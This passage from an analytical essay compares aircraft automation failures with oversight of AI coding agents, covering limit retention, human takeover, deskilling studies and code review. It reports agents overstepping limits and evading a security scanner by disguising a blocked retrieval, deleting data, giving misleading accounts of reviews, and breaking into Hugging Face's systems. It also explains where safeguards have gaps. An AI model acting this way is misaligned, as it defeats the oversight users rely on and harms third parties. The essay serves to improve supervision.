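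Checking one action at a time can therefore miss the problem, because each action can look acceptable while the sequence leads somewhere the user would never have approved. In an example from OpenAI, a security scanner blocked a model's attempt to retrieve other systems' private solutions. The model then disguised what the scanner was looking for, so that no single step triggered it. A permission prompt works at the level of tracking and regulating, but the error in such cases lies in the control loops above those.

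An agent's behavior also varies from run to run. In the inbox experiment, the same instructions led to deletions in some sessions and not in others. When OpenAI replayed earlier incidents to test its new safeguards, it noted that the model would not necessarily attempt the same misconduct again. A test of an autopilot's logic can establish what it does in a given state, but a test of an agent can only estimate how often it behaves a certain way. Even the result of 0 in 100 sessions before compaction is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

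### Which flight deck remedies carry over

| Remedy on the flight deck | Where it works for agents | Where it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| A display that names the active mode | Permission modes | Limits stated only in conversation |
| Entering a restriction in the system instead of remembering it | Deny rules, sandbox settings, limits stored separately from the summary | Limits that depend on judgement |
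| An independent source of data | File changes, command logs, the state of a database | A second model that reads the same report |
| Checking every combination of modes before release | The program that enforces permissions | The agent's choice of subgoals |

Storing limits separately has the best experimental support. Wang and colleagues placed limits in long sessions and found that ordinary summarising methods kept an average of 17% of them. They then built a tool that extracts the limits from the conversation, stores them apart from the summary and adds them back after each compaction. It kept more than 90%, and the models followed the limits in 93% to 96% of test questions. The questions were multiple-choice, and answering them is easier than obeying a limit for hours. However, a smaller check with agents using tools found that ordinary compaction caused the same kind of loss. A program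 could also display the stored list to show users which limits still applied, which would be the closest equivalent to an annunciator for instructions.

Settings outside the conversation are stronger still, because they apply even when the agent's context doesn't include them. For its own use of Codex, OpenAI uses a configuration file to remove full-access mode from the options. But rules that match the text of commands have gaps. Anthropic's check for dangerous deletions covers two deletion commands and can miss some forms of them, and the company notes that other commands can delete the same files. Rules that restrict effects, such as operating system limits on which folders the agent can write to, leave fewer ways around them.

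Some safeguards rely on labels. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex always asks before it uses an outside tool's destructive function if the tool labels that function destructive. A destructive function without the label would get past this check, much as the false height at Amsterdam got through because the altimeter had labelled it usable.

Independent evidence is probably the easiest remedy to adopt, because the log of an agent's actions already exists and the agent's final message does not alter it. The Tara researchers caught the misleading reviews by comparing the two. A user can check which files the agent opened and what changed in the database before believing that a task is complete. The questions that Mauro and colleagues want pilots to be able to answer about every mode also suit an agent well, but the agent's own answers are weaker evidence because they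 come from the loop being checked.

The flight deck offers no tested remedy for the subgoals themselves. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well as runs grew longer, so it trained its model to remember them over long runs. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session and alert the user. In the replays, the new safeguards caught considerably more misconduct than the old ones, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be of low severity. It published no counts. One of the low-severity cases was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop if it had not timed out.

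## Human takeover from AI agents

Eventually a supervisor sees in the log that an agent has gone wrong, or the agent stops. A person then has to take over work the automation was doing a moment earlier, as the co-pilots of Air France 447 had to.

When the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was level, at the planned altitude and close to the planned speed. The pilots knew where they were going but had no target pitch or thrust, and the aircraft's state kept changing while they looked for them.

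When an AI agent stops partway through a task, the user usually has time to take over but doesn't know what state the work is in. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to make a shop's billing program store prices in cents instead of dollars, and the agent stops after changing 25 of the 40 files involved. Nothing gets worse while the user thinks, as long as nobody runs the program. But the code in some files now treats 1,999 as $19.99, while the code in others treats it as $1,999. To finish the job by hand, the user has to find out which files the agent changed, what it planned to do next and why it stopped.

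In ECOM's terms, the pilots kept the plan and got the lower control loops back. The AI agent's user had also handed over much of the plan, so taking over means rebuilding the monitoring loop from the files and the log.

| | Autopilot disconnects in cruise | Agent stops partway through a task |
|---|---|---|
| State at the handover | Usually good | Often inconsistent |
| While the person thinks | The flight path drifts | Usually nothing changes |
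| What the person lacks | A pitch and thrust to aim for | The agent's plan, and knowledge of what it did |
| Safe first response | Hold the existing attitude and thrust | Leave everything as it is, or restore the earlier files |

### How often people step in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions, many of them with Claude Code. Anthropic measured the length of each turn, which runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 45 minutes, up from 25 minutes about three months earlier.

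Users with about ten sessions of experience interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. Experienced users also let the agent run without approving any action more often. Users with 750 sessions did this in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users.

Anthropic attributes the rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% to a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each action and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. This is plausible, but it also means that some of the added interruptions may replace refusals at the approval prompt, so the rise does not show that experienced users catch more mistakes.

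Few of these interruptions looked like emergencies. In 32% of them, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Only 7% came from users who wanted to take the next step themselves, and another 7% from users who had received enough help to continue alone. Most people who step in are therefore redirecting the agent, like a crew that moves from VNAV to the mode control panel instead of disconnecting everything and flying by hand.

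Claude Code also stops on its own, and on complex tasks it asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping (35%) was to offer a choice between approaches. The user then regains control with a question to answer, which is much easier to handle than the burst of failure messages on Air France 447. But Anthropic cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments, and a Claude model classified the reasons for stopping.

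Agents need more human help on longer tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers coding agents inside the company's research organisation. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI takes this as a sign that agents still need a lot of steering.

Neither company counts the cases that most resemble Air France 447, in which an agent fails without warning and a person has to finish the work unaided. The rates are also ambiguous as measures of supervision, because the intervention rate is zero both for a user whose agent makes no mistakes and for a user who never checks its work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) adds that the rate does not distinguish people who understand the agent's code from people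 who only react when its output fails.

### Whether supervisors keep the skills to check the work

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a small-scale experiment on the sudden return of control, in which 354 people worked through a series of fraction problems. A randomly chosen 191 had an AI assistant that would give the solution to anyone who typed "answer?", and the other 163 worked alone. The first group then lost the assistant without warning, and both groups attempted the same three further problems. The people who had used the assistant did worse and persisted less than those who had worked alone.

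*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises trials, apparently including this one, with 1,222 people in total, and reports a loss of about 0.42 standard deviations in unaided performance. If scores are normally distributed, the average person who had received help would rank at about the 34th percentile of those who had not. People who had asked for solutions instead of hints accounted for most of the loss.

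Such brief help can hardly erase anyone's knowledge of fractions. It more likely reduces people's effort or readiness because they were out of the loop a minute earlier. The Air France 447 accident also raised the question of whether professionals gradually lose a skill when they leave it to the automation for years.

The best-known evidence of skill decay comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, by Budzyń and colleagues, describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. The researchers looked only at procedures done without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 such procedures in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

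The study was not randomised, and critics found several weaknesses. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the before and after groups of patients differed in ways that affect detection, and the number of adenomas per procedure did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested the same question in Norway by giving doctors the AI and then taking it away. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before they had the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after losing it. The seven inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, but after losing it their rate was not significantly different from their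 starting rate, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

This is reassuring but not conclusive. The margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the Polish one. Spotting polyps is also a perceptual skill, and the doctors kept doing the rest of the procedure themselves. In the test of Boeing 747 pilots, hand-flying skills held up much better after long periods of automation than the thinking skills that the automation had replaced, and AI agents take over a great deal of thinking.

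Programmers may also fail to acquire the skill in the first place. In an experiment by Shen and Tamkin, which *Brainrot* (2026) says had 52 participants, programmers learned to use an unfamiliar software library with or without AI help. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and were not significantly faster. People who kept engaging with the problem lost less than those who delegated it, though participants chose how they worked. In contrast, Contractor and Reyes found in an experiment with 211 people that those given an AI assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a later test without it. Most of the gain remained a week later, and it came mainly from people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. AI assistance therefore doesn't always weaken skill, but delegating the whole task seems to, and coding agents encourage this.

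Direct tests of checking are rarer. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a four-week study by Rani and colleagues in which people judged claims in dialogue with an AI. Their judgements improved while they used the AI. Over the four weeks, however, they got no better at judging claims before using it, and their accuracy on new items just after using it declined.

The study closest to an actual takeover from an agent is *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), in which 54 computer science students built a web-based variant of tic-tac-toe. Half had an agent that edited their files, and the others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. All the students then answered 12 questions about their own code, mostly without seeing it, and spent up to 20 minutes adding features without the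 agent.

The students with the agent finished the game faster and more accurately, but they understood their code much less well, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. They were not much better at adding the features, although they had started from better code, and they did worse once the researchers allowed for the quality of that code. Their weaker understanding made the takeover harder, which offset much of the benefit of the better code.

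Students who reviewed the agent's edits more closely, accepting them file by file, answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for those who let edits through automatically. But these groups had only seven and six students, and the first group had known more to begin with. The students also were not warned about the questions, and they used GPT-4.1, an old model by 2026 standards.

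The students with the agent at least recognised that they understood less, while most airline pilots who could not explain a VNAV descent seemed unaware of the gap. Practising programmers express similar worries. In the survey *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64.2% named skill degradation as a problem, and the same share named reduced understanding of generated code. One participant had built a project with unfamiliar tools and could check what it did but not its code. That person would be badly placed to take over, however well they had kept their skills in the languages they knew.

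### Review when the agent writes most of the code

In the simulator flights that Woltjer and colleagues analysed, weaker crews made observations in the lower loops that never reached the plan. Code review is one of the main ways such observations reach people in software teams. A programmer submits a set of changes as a pull request, and a colleague reads and approves it before someone merges it into the main program.

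He, Agarwal and colleagues followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026 (*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, 2026). In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year by using AI. By April 2026, developers were submitting 2.09 times as many as in early 2025, and about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

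| Measure | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |

Pull requests grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, and reviewers approved the extra ones without comment.

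The percentages understate the change. For every 100 pull requests at the start, the company had about 310 at the end. Reviewers commented on roughly 65 of these, up from 39, so they did more detailed reviewing in total. But the number that no person reviewed at all rose from about 11 to about 99.

Despite this, the usual measures of quality hardly changed. Developers merged 91% of pull requests at the start and 85% at the end. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

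The flat revert rate is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because developers would have had to revert more changes if thinner review had let through many that broke things immediately. The rate could also have stayed flat because human reviewers had never caught much, or because the AI reviewers caught as much as the humans had.

It is much less informative about slow or hidden damage. A revert requires someone to notice a fault, trace it to a particular change and decide that undoing the change is better than repairing it. He and colleagues point out that reverts and quick fixes don't capture undetected defects, service failures or code that is becoming harder to maintain. Boeing's count of altimeter events had a similar weakness, because it relied on pilots' reports.

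Reverts also don't measure understanding, which reviewers gain by reading their colleagues' code. If a change fails a year later, the person who takes over may be the first human to read it.

The company had unlimited budgets for AI tools, so its experience is not typical. Elsewhere, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than human ones. But when people in open-source projects submitted work written with AI, 79% of the merged pull requests received no outside review or comment, according to *On Autopilot?* (2026). People may review a change more closely when it is submitted under an agent's name.

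Losing touch with the code would matter less if supervisors used the time saved to think about goals and plans. There are some signs at OpenAI that they keep this role, since high-level planning remained a minimal share of what the agents produced and people still chose the research priorities. But good plans depend on accurate observations, and those increasingly come from the agents. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote that researchers depend more and more on models "even to perceive the world" and that he barely looks at raw code.

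Asking people to approve every step would not restore the link. Willison argues that a person who has to click "OK" every few steps will not supervise safely, because the confirmations become tiring. That person is busy with the lower loops without really checking them, and has less attention left for the plan.

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing people's understanding directly, which intervention rates and revert rates do not measure. An independent auditor would choose a piece of work, and the people responsible would have to explain it without AI help, as in a thesis defense. At least one of them would have to understand each key aspect. If they failed, work that depended on it would stop until they had filled the gap in their understanding. Nobody has yet published results from such audits, and people would presumably prepare for the ones they expected.

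### Pausing and undoing

Scrambled control depends on a real or perceived shortage of time. The crew of Air France 447 could not stop the aircraft to think, but the user of a coding agent can usually interrupt it and think while the files stay as they are. Most software projects also use version control, so the user can restore the files to their state before the agent began.

In the rough calculation for a crew, the work grew without limit once each hasty response created at least one new event to interpret. But a user who restores the earlier files removes those events without having to interpret them. In the billing example, the user can discard all 25 changed files, lose perhaps an hour of the agent's work, and start again with a better instruction. Users lose this advantage if they tell the agent to fix each new error as it appears, because that keeps the cycle of fixes and new errors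 running at the agent's speed.

Some of an agent's actions remain in effect after a person pauses it, as the public submission by OpenAI's model did. Anthropic judged that 0.8% of a random sample of almost a million actions by agents using its models were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If these were spread evenly, an agent that took 100 actions would have a 55% chance of taking at least one irreversible action. They probably cluster in certain kinds of work, though, so some sessions have a lot and many have none. Anthropic used a Claude model to make these judgements and could not always tell whether an action was real or part of a test.

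Stopping is itself risky for some agents. Anthropic's sample included agents that traded cryptocurrency and others that monitored running systems. If such an agent stops, prices keep moving or faults keep developing, so its supervisor is closer to a pilot whose autopilot has disconnected. The supervisor needs an equivalent of the pilot's memorised pitch and thrust settings, such as a rule for closing open trades.

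Running many agents at once also weakens the advantage, by leaving less time to supervise each one. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. At that ratio, a researcher who did nothing but supervise would have had about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work.

If each agent works for 30 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of a supervisor's attention, one supervisor can keep up with four agents, because their checks fill the 40-minute cycle. A fifth agent creates a queue. Agents that stop while they wait only cause delay, but agents that carry on with a mistaken plan produce more work to check while the supervisor is busy. The supervisor then runs short of time much as the pilots did, although a supervisor can choose to run fewer agents.

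Undoing an agent's changes also gets harder when a second agent has built on its files. Restoring the old files breaks the second agent's work, so the supervisor has to understand both agents' work before deciding what to keep. Pausing helps only if someone knows which agents to pause. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and about a week passed before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.
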